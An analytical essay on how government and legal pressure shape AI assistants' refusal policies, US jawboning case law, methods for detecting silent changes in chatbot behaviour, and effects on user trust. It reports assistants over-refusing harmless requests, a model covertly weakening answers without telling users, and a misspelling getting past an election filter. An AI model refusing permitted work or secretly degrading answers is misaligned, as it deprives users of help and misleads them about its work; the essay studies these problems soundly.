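The less a campaign costs, the more the company has to offer. If the campaign cost only 10 points, the safeguards would have to be worth 91. Maxwell and colleagues tested the general prediction with data on toxic chemicals. They used growing membership of conservation groups as a sign of a greater threat of regulation, and found that this threat led companies to cut their toxic releases. A widely reported death probably has a similar effect on chatbot safety, because it brings together parents, lawyers and legislators who would otherwise have to find one another.

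The model fits some of OpenAI's measures for teenagers, which arrived before most of the laws and left out some of what those laws require. It fits Canada less well, because the government introduced its bill less than four months after OpenAI's promises. Perhaps the promises offered too little, or the public had already done most of the work of organising. The promises were also too vague to value easily, whereas campaigners can look up how much pollution a factory releases. And OpenAI's promises about ChatGPT couldn't reassure people about other companies' chatbots, such as Grok.

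### The asymmetry of blame

A single harmful answer can lead to a lawsuit, a hearing and headlines about a named victim, while a needless refusal usually wastes a few minutes of one person's time. In the earlier invented example, lowering the classifier's cut-off blocked 90 more harmful requests and 39,960 more harmless ones. If each harmless block wasted five minutes, users lost 3,330 hours in total, but no one lost enough time to go to the press about it.

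Scrutiny can change a company's choice of cut-off. With the same figures, lowering it makes sense only if the company considers one missed harmful request at least 444 times as bad as one needless refusal. Suppose the company put that ratio at 200 before a scandal. Afterwards, when the next miss could bring in a regulator, it might raise the ratio to 1,000 and lower the cut-off, even though neither the model nor its users had changed. Some of that shift may be a justified correction, if the company had been giving too little weight to victims, but the rest mainly protects the company.

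This asymmetry is weaker when the refusals fall on a small group of people who talk to each other. Biologists and security specialists soon noticed Fable 5's filter and complained in public. Absurd refusals can also make the news, as when Google's AI Mode wouldn't say who won the 2020 election. But refusals spread thinly across many users may go unnoticed until someone looks for them. Tang of the Associated Press reported Claude's refusals to write pamphlets against certain foreign leaders after the Oversight Board had tested for them with thousands of requests.

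### What pulls the other way

Paying customers are the strongest force against tightening, because they can leave. A customer who is refused can ask a rival assistant the same question within seconds, and if the rival answers, the first company may have lost a sale without preventing anything. This matters less when rivals are worse. Fable 5 still led Mercor's coding test with the stricter July filter, so many programmers had reason to put up with it. Models that anyone can download add to the pressure against tightening, since their makers can't put a new filter on copies already running on other people's computers.

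Competition matters less once a rule binds every company. If only one assistant refuses teenagers' questions about hunting rifles, those teenagers may switch to another, but switching won't get them an answer if a law makes every assistant refuse. A company that has already tightened its rules may want a law that makes its rivals do the same, which could be one reason OpenAI endorsed Adam's Law in California.

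These forces also reach different people inside a company. Law professor Paul Gowder's *High Court Murthy Case Accepts Social Media Companies’ Autonomy* describes large social networks in which different teams balance revenue interests that often conflict. Government pressure is one of the things that influence their decisions, but it doesn't control them. The same is probably true of AI companies, where sales staff hear from customers and lawyers hear from regulators.

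### Jawboning in US law

American courts allow officials to persuade but not coerce, so much of the law on jawboning concerns how to distinguish the two. The difference matters because informal censorship is harder to contest than a statute. Calvert (2026) points out in *The JAWBONE Act* that a law restricting speech is public and that courts can review it promptly.

The basic rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books and magazines it considered "objectionable" for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation, reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, and sent the lists to the police. Max Silverstein, a wholesaler who received at least 35 of these notices, collected unsold copies from shops and returned them to the publishers. A police officer usually visited him to ask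 what he had done in response.

The commission had no power to ban anything, and several of the listed books weren't legally obscene. But the Court held that Silverstein had not complied voluntarily, because people don't lightly ignore officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The Court also objected that publishers got no hearing before the commission listed their books, and that a scheme meant to protect young people also kept the books from adults.

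The publishers sued, but Silverstein, the distributor, did not. The Court reasoned that a distributor who can't sell a few titles is unlikely to lose enough money to sue. An AI company is in a similar position if officials want its assistant to stop answering one kind of question.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), reproduced by FindLaw (2024), the Supreme Court applied the rule to Maria Vullo, New York's former chief financial regulator. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that after a school shooting in Florida she told Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. All nine justices agreed that the NRA had a valid claim if this was true, since an offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to punish them. The NRA's insurance programmes had broken state law,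 but that did not defeat its claim.

To decide whether an official has made a threat, many lower courts consider four things:

- the official's words and tone
- the official's power over the recipient
- whether the recipient took the message as a threat
- whether the message mentioned bad consequences

None of these is decisive on its own.

Despite the NRA's victory, the Second Circuit held in *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025) that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from personal liability unless the law they broke was already clearly established. The Supreme Court declined to hear the NRA's appeal on 23 February 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, 2026), which let the ruling stand (Foretek, *Supreme Court Won't Review NRA's Qualified Immunity Case*, 2026).

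In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), a case that Missouri's Andrew Bailey had helped bring, two states and five social media users said that federal officials had pressed platforms into suppressing posts about Covid-19 and elections. Six justices held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case (majority opinion, FindLaw 2024). The plaintiffs hadn't shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had probably caused particular restrictions, or that officials were likely to cause more.

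### What a company or a user would have to prove

A company that sued would have to show that an official's conduct, seen in context, conveyed a threat intended to punish or suppress protected speech. The company already has much of the evidence, because it knows what the official said and how it responded.

It is less certain that a chatbot's answers count as protected speech. FIRE notes that lawsuits against Character.AI have raised the question, and warns that officials could dictate answers if the First Amendment didn't cover them. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) told the FTC that the First Amendment protects both the answers and the choices that go into building a model. It added that every model reflects subjective choices, so there is no "unaltered" version for a regulator to restore.

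Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson cautioned in *Vullo* that coercion alone doesn't violate the First Amendment, because enforcing any law involves coercion. The order against Fable 5, for example, was plainly coercive, but its stated purpose was to keep a capability from foreign militaries, not to suppress an opinion.

Users would have a much harder case. After *Murthy*, a user who wanted a court to stop the pressure would have to show that:

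- the assistant had refused the user's own requests
- a particular official's pressure, and not the company's own judgement, had probably caused the refusals
- this was likely to happen again
- an order against the official would make a difference

Establishing dates would be particularly difficult. Louisiana and Missouri complained that Facebook had restricted a state legislator's post but did not say when, and the Court found no evidence linking the restriction to officials. A chatbot's refusal leaves even less of a record unless the user saves it.

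The Court also held that people can't sue merely because platforms have restricted other people's posts. A listener must have a specific connection to the speaker. Someone whose own question an assistant refuses to answer may have that connection, but the Court didn't decide that in *Murthy*.

### When officials are right to warn

These rulings leave officials plenty of room to complain. *Vullo* allows them to criticise a view forcefully and urge others to reject it. *Bantam Books* allows police to talk privately with a distributor if they are genuinely trying to help him obey a valid law. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts acknowledge that the line between coercion and persuasion isn't always clear. The *Murthy* parties settled in March 2026, and the three federal bodies bound by the settlement may still tell platforms that a post is false or harmful, as long as they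 don't threaten punishment (DiResta, 2026, *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*).

There are good reasons to protect such warnings. Officials sometimes know things that companies don't, and companies may want to hear them. In early 2020 Facebook asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for reliable information on Covid-19. A security agency that learns of a dangerous jailbreak should be able to tell the developer the same day, without waiting for a new law. Victims also gain if a minister's criticism gets a company to act sooner.

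An official who gives a warning often has the power to punish, so even a polite message can sound like a threat. To address this, one US cybersecurity agency told platforms that it would neither reward nor penalise them for how they handled the reports of election misinformation it passed on. Ministers could give AI companies the same assurance, though it would be hard to believe from a minister who was also threatening legislation.

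### Four tests of cause

The majority's reasoning in *Murthy* can also help people outside court judge whether pressure caused a change. The justices noted that Facebook had announced stricter Covid rules before White House officials began contacting it. They accepted Twitter's stated reason for removing one plaintiff's content, its ban on sharing intimate images without consent. LinkedIn had restricted another plaintiff's posts, although the record showed no White House contact with LinkedIn. The platforms were still enforcing their Covid rules in 2023, when the government was winding down its pandemic response.

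Each of these observations corresponds to a general test:

- **Order of events.** Pressure can't have caused a change that came before it, unless the company saw the pressure coming. A change that came afterwards may still have had another cause.
- **Stated reason.** Companies like to credit their own values, so an admission that officials prompted a change is stronger evidence than a denial.
- **Unpressed rivals.** If competitors that faced no pressure made the same change, something else probably explains it, such as new research or complaints from users.
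- **Reversal.** If a company drops a rule when the pressure ends, the pressure was probably keeping it in place. If the rule stays, that shows little, because the company may have come to agree with it.

The table applies them to the main change in each of five cases.

| Case and change | Order of events | Stated reason | Unpressed rivals | Reversal | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5: July cybersecurity classifier | After the order | To block the reported technique | No matching change known | Eased in September, after the order ended | The order |
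| Grok: January image limits | After the first inquiries | Learning of the misuse | Already refused such requests | None known; cases still open | Regulators and public anger |
| Tumbler Ridge: wider criteria for police reports | Before the shooting | Advice from experts | Not known | None known; pressure continues | Not the ministers |
| Gemini in India: election limits | Announced before the complaint | Caution about elections | Not known | Largely dropped by autumn 2026 | Google's election policy |
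| Pentagon: Anthropic's offer to drop most limits | After the demand | Not known | No fair comparison, as the Pentagon wanted the same from all suppliers | Talks collapsed | The demand |

The order of events was the most useful test of what caused the changes. It rules out India's complaint and Canada's ministers, but not other sources of pressure. OpenAI probably revised its criteria after Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025, so earlier pressure from lawsuits may have contributed.

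Comparing a company with its rivals was hardest. In the Grok case, that comparison showed that companies can have their own reasons for such a rule, so pressure may mainly have affected when xAI adopted it. Where no suitable rival exists, the company's behaviour in other countries can be used instead, as with the limits on standalone Grok that applied only in Britain.

Fable 5 is the only one of the five cases in which the pressure clearly eased, though the Commerce Department kept the power to reimpose its controls. The timing of the September change fits the idea that the order had kept the strict filter in place. But the change also relaxed a rule that was older than the order, so customer complaints and a better classifier probably contributed too.

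The Pentagon row shows that the same tests work for loosening.

The JAWBONE Act, which US Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced in June 2026, would make it easier to establish whether government pressure came before a change in a chatbot. According to *A New Bill Takes Aim at Government Pressure* (McKinney, 2026), the bill would let people sue officials who coerce AI providers, or try to, into acting against lawful speech. It would also create a system for disclosing the government's communications with those companies, so researchers could compare the date of an official's message with the date of a change. The bill wouldn't reveal requests from other governments, such as Canada's or India's.

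## Does an assistant stay consistent, and how can outsiders tell when it changes?

To test whether pressure came before a change, outsiders need to know when the change happened, and companies don't always announce it. Outsiders can estimate the date by comparing an assistant's answers over time. Who asks, where and how has to stay the same across the comparison, because the same assistant can treat a request differently when any of these varies.

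### Five kinds of inconsistency

The most familiar kind of inconsistency is change over time. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked chatbots to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of an argument that misuses evolutionary biology to present migration as a genetic threat to ethnic groups. In tests that ended on 3 November 2025, Grok 4's website gave scores from 10 to 92. In tests that began five days later, it gave 70 to 75, while Grok 4's developer interface (API) still gave about 25. Between the two rounds of tests, Elon Musk reposted a claim that xAI had updated Grok's system prompt, but xAI published no documentation.

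An assistant can also differ between countries, as Grok's image tools do for people with British internet addresses.

Differences between accounts are often deliberate. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, organisations that already use Opus 4.8 through its cybersecurity verification programme can get Opus 5 with fewer restrictions on hacking-related work. Anthropic also says it is tuning its classifiers to consider "account trust signals", which it doesn't list. Two unverified customers might therefore be treated differently without knowing why.

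The same model can also behave differently in different products. When Scarso and colleagues put their question to Claude Opus 4.1 on Claude's website, it refused to give a score all 15 times. Through the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software, it gave a score of 25 all 20 times. Hidden instructions on the website might explain the difference, but the researchers couldn't establish the cause.

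Finally, small changes in wording can change the answer, as when a misspelling got Gemini to discuss an election. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent five models the same 36 biology requests under four system prompts. Refusal rates varied across the prompts by at most 7 percentage points for the two Claude models and by 27 to 87 points for the three models from other companies.

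### Why a model's name guarantees so little

At best, a name identifies the trained model. A company can change the classifiers, hidden instructions and routing (the software that decides which model or server handles a request) while keeping the same name.

Anthropic's August update to Fable 5's biology classifier shows how a staggered rollout can leave two different products under the same name. Anthropic updated its own apps and developer platform on 6 August and said the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft would follow. Until then, a student using Fable 5 through one of those companies would probably have encountered the old, stricter filter.

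Routing can fail without anyone intending a change. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) recall in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic worsened Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone identified the problem. At the peak, the bugs affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Developers can often choose a model version that the company promises not to change. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that the company may still modify the model to deal with a new jailbreak, and that outsiders rarely check.

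Outsiders who count refusals will miss some changes, because a model can keep answering but give worse answers. At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without notifying users. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this in a 319-page technical document and expected it to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

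Models may be steadier than these cases suggest. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behaviour varied less within a family of models than between families. For example, the rate of needless refusals rose only from 6.6 per cent in Llama-2-7B to 8.6 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. But anyone can download Llama, and a downloaded copy stays the same, whereas the provider of an online service can replace its filters and instructions overnight.

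### How to detect a change

An outsider can detect many changes with a fairly simple routine:

1. Save a dated copy of each written policy and compare every new version with the last, word by word.
2. Write a fixed set of prompts, including some that any assistant should answer and some that it should refuse.
3. Send the prompts on a regular schedule, several times each, from the same country and the same kind of account.
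4. Record the full answer, the time, the product and the model that answered, including any fallback.
5. Send the same prompts to a model that hasn't changed, as a control.

Outsiders need their own archive of companies' policies because companies often don't provide one. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026) examined six platforms that people use for romantic conversations with AI, including Grok, and found that most offered no access to earlier versions of their policies. Under Grok's terms for users worldwide, a new date at the top of the document is sufficient notice of a change.

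Comparing the exact wording of policies matters because a small edit can change what a policy covers, and a newly dated version can leave the rules as they were. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the French company Mistral added "on your Mistral AI Account" to a sentence about training data, which limited the sentence to people with accounts. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) compared xAI's October 2026 privacy policy with the previous one and found that the rules on disclosing users' data were the same.

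Outsiders need to repeat each test because a model can answer identical requests differently, so a single test can make it look stricter or looser than it is. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to repeat a Wikipedia article on anti-abortion movements. The model had not refused in their regular monitoring, but when they sent the request 100 more times, it refused 75 times.

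The scoring method can also make a model seem to change when it hasn't. Dai and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but", which they had collected from each model's first set of answers. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic apologise less when they refuse. If a company changes how its model words refusals, a count based on a fixed list of phrases could fall even though the model is just as strict. Reading a sample of answers by hand each time would catch this.

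Testing a control model that can't have changed protects against mistakes in the test itself. If its refusals also rise, the fault probably lies in the scoring or the prompts. The control should run on the tester's own computer, because a hosting company can replace a model too. Chauvin and colleagues report that in January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

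They found that switch with a much cheaper test. A language model chooses each word, or part of a word, by scoring the candidates. For some very short inputs, the top two candidates are almost tied, so even a tiny change to the model can tip the choice consistently towards one of them. The researchers found such inputs for 53 online models and checked them daily for 23 days. Eight models changed and stayed changed, and Together AI's public record confirmed one of the switches. Hourly checks would have cost about 52 cents per model per year.

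This method can't show whether the assistant refuses more, and it would probably miss a new safety classifier, since a one-word input is unlikely to trigger one. The monitoring covered cheap models but not the most expensive ones. The method works best for deciding when to run the full set of prompts.

### Is the difference more than chance?

Suppose an assistant refuses 20 of 500 prompts in May (4 per cent) and 45 of the same 500 in July (9 per cent). A two-proportion test compares this gap with the gap that chance would usually produce.

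Across both months, the assistant refused 65 of 1,000 prompts, or 6.5 per cent. If nothing had changed, the typical chance difference between the two months, called the standard error, would be:

√(0.065 × 0.935 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.0156

The observed gap is 5 percentage points, about 3.2 times the standard error of 1.56 points. If nothing had really changed, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about once in 750 comparisons, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The true increase is probably between 2 and 8 percentage points.

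This test treats the two months as separate samples, but both months used the same prompts. McNemar's test, which Weidener and colleagues used, counts only the prompts whose result changed. If 30 prompts went from answered to refused and 5 went the other way, z is (30 − 5) ÷ √35, or about 4.2. However many prompts changed in each direction, a net rise of 25 refusals here gives a z of at least 3.1, so the conclusion holds.

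Sending each of 500 prompts five times gives 2,500 answers, but an assistant that starts refusing a prompt may refuse it all five times. Counting those refusals as independent evidence would make the result look more certain than it is. A simple solution is to count a prompt as refused if the assistant refused it in most runs.

Frequent monitoring also produces false alarms. Someone who checks 52 topics every two weeks makes 1,352 comparisons a year, and should expect about two gaps as large as this one even if nothing changes. Retesting the suspicious topic with new repeats can separate most false alarms from real changes.

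Even a convincing result shows only that the assistant's behaviour changed between May and July. The company might have retrained the model, added a classifier, edited the system prompt or made a routing mistake. Testing the app and the API separately can narrow this down, since a change that appears only in the app probably comes from something the app adds. But these tests can't show why the company made the change. A minister's letter in June would fit the dates, but so would a lawsuit or an undisclosed jailbreak.

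### What researchers have found

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early study with this design, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 directly answered 21 of 100 sensitive questions in March but only 5 in June. The share of 1,506 opinion survey questions it answered fell from 97.6 to 22.1 per cent. GPT-3.5's direct answers to the sensitive questions rose from 2 to 8.

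Chen and colleagues also measured how much GPT-3.5's answers to the opinion survey varied by chance. When they ran the same version twice, 2.8 per cent of answers changed for the March version and 7 per cent for the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27 per cent changed, so randomness couldn't account for most of the difference.

Another of their tests shows how easily a score can mislead. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without errors fell from 52 per cent in March to 10 per cent in June, mainly because the June version added formatting marks around the code. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70 per cent of the June answers worked.

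Dai and colleagues built a system that repeats its tests automatically. About every two weeks in 2025, they used it to ask models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles on social issues. They kept the version of each article fixed so that edits couldn't affect the results. Refusals were rare overall, between 1.2 and 3.9 per cent, but rose sharply on some topics without any announcement. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles about Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent. But each topic had at most ten articles, so this was about four more refusals, which could be chance.

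The evidence on abortion is better because the researchers ran follow-up tests. GPT-5's refusal rate on the subject rose from zero to 20 per cent in the week of 2 September, and GPT-4.1's reached 30 per cent soon afterwards. The researchers then sent GPT-4.1 several of the prompts 100 times each. It refused the prompt about the article "History of abortion" every time and never refused the one about an unrelated article, "Skilled worker". This shows that the refusals were systematic, but without earlier sets of 100 for comparison, the exact size of the change is unknown.

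Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication on 3 September, and Dai and colleagues suggested it might be connected to the rise in GPT-5's refusals but left the cause open. The refusals had already risen the day before, so if the bill prompted them, the cause was the debate over it, not its passage. The models' own explanations do little to settle the question. GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as the reason for about 70 per cent of its refusals, including its refusal to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs, yet it repeated longer articles in more than 380 cases.

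In May 2026 Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models, including three successive versions of Claude Opus, on 141 biology prompts, five times each. The prompts came in sets of three that asked for the same kind of task with increasingly dangerous targets, from ordinary human proteins to toxins and pathogens.

| Share of prompts refused | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless target | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
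| Borderline target | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dangerous target | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and 21 of them involved harmless targets. There were no prompts that Opus 4.6 had refused and Opus 4.7 usually answered. Opus 4.7 was therefore stricter but no better at spotting danger, since the older versions already refused every prompt in the most dangerous group. The researchers work for a company called Applied Scientific Intelligence and say they had run into such refusals themselves, which may have influenced what they chose to test. But the prompts and scoring are largely public, so others can check them.

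Nearly all of the Claude refusals gave the same reason, which suggests that a filter produced them. The tests took place before the US order against Fable 5, so the order can't have caused the refusals. The tests compared the versions as Anthropic was running them in May, and the older ones may have behaved differently when they were new.

Some new versions are less strict than the ones they replace. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases of models that handle both images and text, and found that newer GPT and Claude models refused much less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model from China refused more often.

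AI companies also change their written policies without clearly disclosing what changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of 12 AI developers' safety frameworks, which set out how they manage catastrophic risks, and checked whether each company's own account of a revision would have told a reader what had changed. Of 392 significant changes in revisions that came with an account, 252 (64 per cent) were not clearly identifiable from it. The accounts mentioned the general kind of change for 134 of these, but did not mention the other 118 (30 per cent of the 392) at all.

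Seventy per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment were not clearly identifiable, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. Google DeepMind, for example, removed the figure "2x" from its threshold for AI that speeds up research, but said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Anthropic published marked-up copies of five of its seven revisions, showing every edit, but not of the largest, version 3.0, which dropped its promise to pause. Zhu also found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version number.

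Zhu used Claude models for much of the sorting, and no one else independently repeated it. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, so the 64 per cent figure is less certain than the finding that many changes were hard to trace. California law and the EU's code of practice now require companies to explain revisions, but neither requires the list of every changed commitment that Zhu proposes.

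### Is consistency overrated?

Companies cannot correct an assistant's mistakes without changing it. OpenAI had to change GPT-4o to stop it flattering people, and Anthropic had to change Fable 5's biology filter to stop it blocking students' questions.

This is a good argument against freezing an assistant, but it doesn't justify changing one secretly. Without a record of earlier behaviour, users can't tell a correction from a new mistake. Scarso and colleagues considered Claude Opus 4.1's refusal to rate the pseudo-scientific argument the most defensible response in their study. Later versions gave the argument a score of 15, and the researchers found no public explanation. Anthropic might have had a good reason for the change, or might not have noticed it.

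Keeping a filter's rules secret can make the filter harder to get around, but a company can still give the date and subject of a change, as Anthropic did when it listed the August biology update on its help page.

Correcting mistakes is also a weak justification for an assistant refusing one phrasing of a question and answering another. This inconsistency is most likely to benefit people who keep trying, and someone trying to misuse the assistant has more reason to do that than a student who asks once and gives up. Other differences are easier to justify, since a new version may fix an old mistake and a verified security specialist may have a good reason to get answers that others don't.

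## How do these changes affect users' trust, and what limits the damage?

Researchers have studied the tightening of Replika, an AI companion app made by the American company Luka, more closely than any of the 2026 cases. About half of Replika's users treat their companion as a romantic partner or spouse, and subscribers could engage in sexual role play with it.

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company had 20 days to meet the authority's requirements or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue. Replika strengthened its age checks and removed sexual role play for users everywhere without warning them, so companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject".

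De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that users didn't know why the removal had happened or how long it would last. Some wrote about heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators of Replika forums on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. The researchers treat the removal as a response to the Italian order, but they date both to the same day. That leaves very little time to build a filter, so Replika may already have been preparing one.

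On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February return to their original companion, with the role play restored. Replika's chief executive said the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". People who joined later did not get that option.

### Why users felt their companion had gone

De Freitas and colleagues first surveyed 101 Replika users to measure their attachment. On average, these users rated their Replika above a close friend for closeness, support and satisfaction, and below only a close family member. In a second survey, 120 users imagined that their Replika and six other things had ceased to exist. Asked how much they would mourn each on a 100-point scale, they gave Replika 64, a favourite brand 47 and a pet 75. They expected to grieve more for Replika than for a favourite app, but not to be more disappointed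 by losing it. Both samples came from fan forums, and Replika's chief executive helped post the second survey, so respondents were probably more devoted than the average user.

The researchers then used software to classify the tone of 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the removal, negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, or from roughly 25 to 38 per cent of all posts. The share hadn't risen like this in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, and those mentioning mental-health problems rose from 4 to 63. The mental-health posts were still fewer than one in 100, and they don't establish that anyone had a diagnosable condition. The negative mood lasted nearly until the data ended, so the study can't show whether the March restoration lifted it.

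To test what was causing the distress, the researchers ran an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps. Each imagined an update that either changed nothing or made the companion cold and rejecting. The researchers also told half of them they could go back to the old version. The table shows their average expected mourning out of 100.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return to the old version |
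|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to go back reduced mourning by about a quarter, but mourning stayed far higher than among users whose companion hadn't changed. De Freitas and colleagues think the option helped by weakening users' sense that the companion had become someone else ("identity discontinuity"). The option also doubled mourning among users whose companion hadn't changed. The researchers suggest that it made these users wonder whether the update had altered something they couldn't see.

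Improvements can have a similar effect. In a final experiment with 302 users, expected mourning was 14 for an unchanged companion, 21 for one that understood language better, and 40 for one that could also hold thousands of conversations and love hundreds of users at once. People who imagined either upgrade agreed that the new version was technically more capable.

These experiments measured reactions to a short description, and most people who use general assistants don't see them as partners. But OpenAI met a similar reaction when it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, with no government involved. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the #Keep4o protest, traces the anger to people's reliance on the model in their work and the bond many had formed with it. Taking away the choice of model turned private grievances into a protest about fairness. *The User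 Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classifies protesters' demands, and several of its categories don't require keeping a model forever, including a fair transition period and an explanation from the company.

### What people did with their apps

People who post angrily about a chatbot may keep using it. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon offers a rare test of whether they leave, because it came within hours of the government's break with Anthropic and pushed users of the two companies' rival apps in opposite directions.

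*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from Sensor Tower, a firm that measures app use. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295 per cent from Friday 27 to Saturday 28 February, and averaged three times their normal level over the four days to 3 March. One-star reviews rose by 775 per cent on the Saturday, then doubled on the Sunday.

Meanwhile, US downloads of Claude doubled in two days, rising by 37 per cent on the Friday and another 51 per cent on the Saturday. On 2 March they passed ChatGPT's for the first time. Downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, rose by only 9 per cent, so general interest in AI apps doesn't explain Claude's jump. Claude had also recently added a feature for importing memories from other assistants, which made switching easier.

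The size of the jump is less certain than its direction. Singh (2026) reports in *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 295% after Pentagon deal; Claude tops US charts* that another measurement firm, Appfigures, put Claude's Saturday rise at 88 per cent.

The effect on ChatGPT looks much smaller when measured by use. Its US downloads rose by 14 per cent on the Friday, then fell by 13 and 5 per cent, ending only about 6 per cent below Thursday's level. Its daily US users fell by 13 per cent on the Saturday but were only 2 per cent below the previous week, so much of that drop was probably the usual weekend dip. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times Claude's, so departures large enough to transform Claude could make little difference to OpenAI. Installing Claude also doesn't mean giving up ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) cited data from the research firm Apptopia showing that one in five AI users already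 used several.

It's hard to say how long the effect lasted, because Sensor Tower's daily figures stop on 3 March, when uninstalls were still rising. By the end of May ChatGPT's share of the assistant market had fallen to 46.4 per cent, below half for the first time, against 27.7 per cent for Gemini and 10.3 per cent for Claude (Fortune, 2026). But three weeks before the Pentagon deal, Fortune had already described ChatGPT as losing ground to Gemini, so the decline can't be attributed to the boycott alone.

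By June, ChatGPT had become the fastest app to reach a billion monthly users even as sentiment towards AI worsened, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). People can distrust a technology and use it more at the same time, so neither opinion polls nor user numbers are enough on their own to judge trust.

### Fable 5's return

Programmers were less emotionally attached to Fable 5 than Replika's users were to their companions, but many relied on it for work. Within days of its return in July, some users reported that the model had got worse, censored basic biology questions and restricted coding, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article in The Batch. Mercor's retest showed that they were right about coding. The biology complaints were probably about a filter that had been in place since the June launch, rather than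 the July change.

Some of the anger was about price, because users had learned that subscribers would soon be able to spend only half of their usage credits on Fable 5 and would have to pay for more. Anthropic extended full access until 12 July. Since complaints about the price and the filter came in the same days, their volume is a poor measure of how much the filter harmed trust.

Users also had reasons for suspicion that a benchmark couldn't remove. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had admitted that Fable 5 was weakening some answers without notice. Goldman adds that developers had complained earlier in the year that the company had quietly made changes to Claude Code that worsened its performance. Someone who knew this history and got a bad answer in July could easily suspect another undisclosed change.

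Businesses had a different worry, because a model they had built into their products had disappeared for 18 days. Those that bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also got it back later than Anthropic's direct customers. A business can protect itself by keeping a second supplier ready, but it then has to test its software on two models and maintain both versions. Using another American supplier wouldn't remove the political risk, since officials had asked OpenAI that same month to limit the release of GPT-5.6. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that other countries now have a strong incentive to build their own models or turn to less restrictive partners.

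### Who trusts a stricter assistant more?

Claude's surge in February shows that people sometimes reward a company for keeping limits. But the limits Anthropic had refused to drop restricted the government. Someone who installed Claude that weekend could approve of the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without ever running into them. By June, people were angry about limits on their own requests.

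Restrictions may tend to raise trust among the people they protect and lower it among those they block, who are often different people. Italy's regulator acted to protect minors, but the subscribers who lost a feature they had paid for were adults, at least under Replika's rules. ChatGPT's limits for teenagers may reassure parents and annoy the teenagers.

The documented gains in trust come mostly from officials, such as those who welcomed xAI's January limits on Grok before Reuters published its retest. Trust based on an announcement can be misplaced, and when safety is at stake, misplaced trust can be worse than distrust. A parent who relies on ChatGPT's alerts may watch a troubled child less closely, but most of those alerts did not arrive in Common Sense Media's tests.

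When a company adds a safeguard within weeks of a death, the bereaved family may well ask why it hadn't done so before. Stricter rules may therefore do more to win the trust of future users' parents than that of the families who are suing.

### The limits Anthropic hid

Most arguments about openness confuse the complaint that a rule is too strict with the complaint that the company hid it. Fable 5's launch makes it possible to separate the two, because the model had visible limits on cybersecurity and biology and a hidden limit on building advanced AI.

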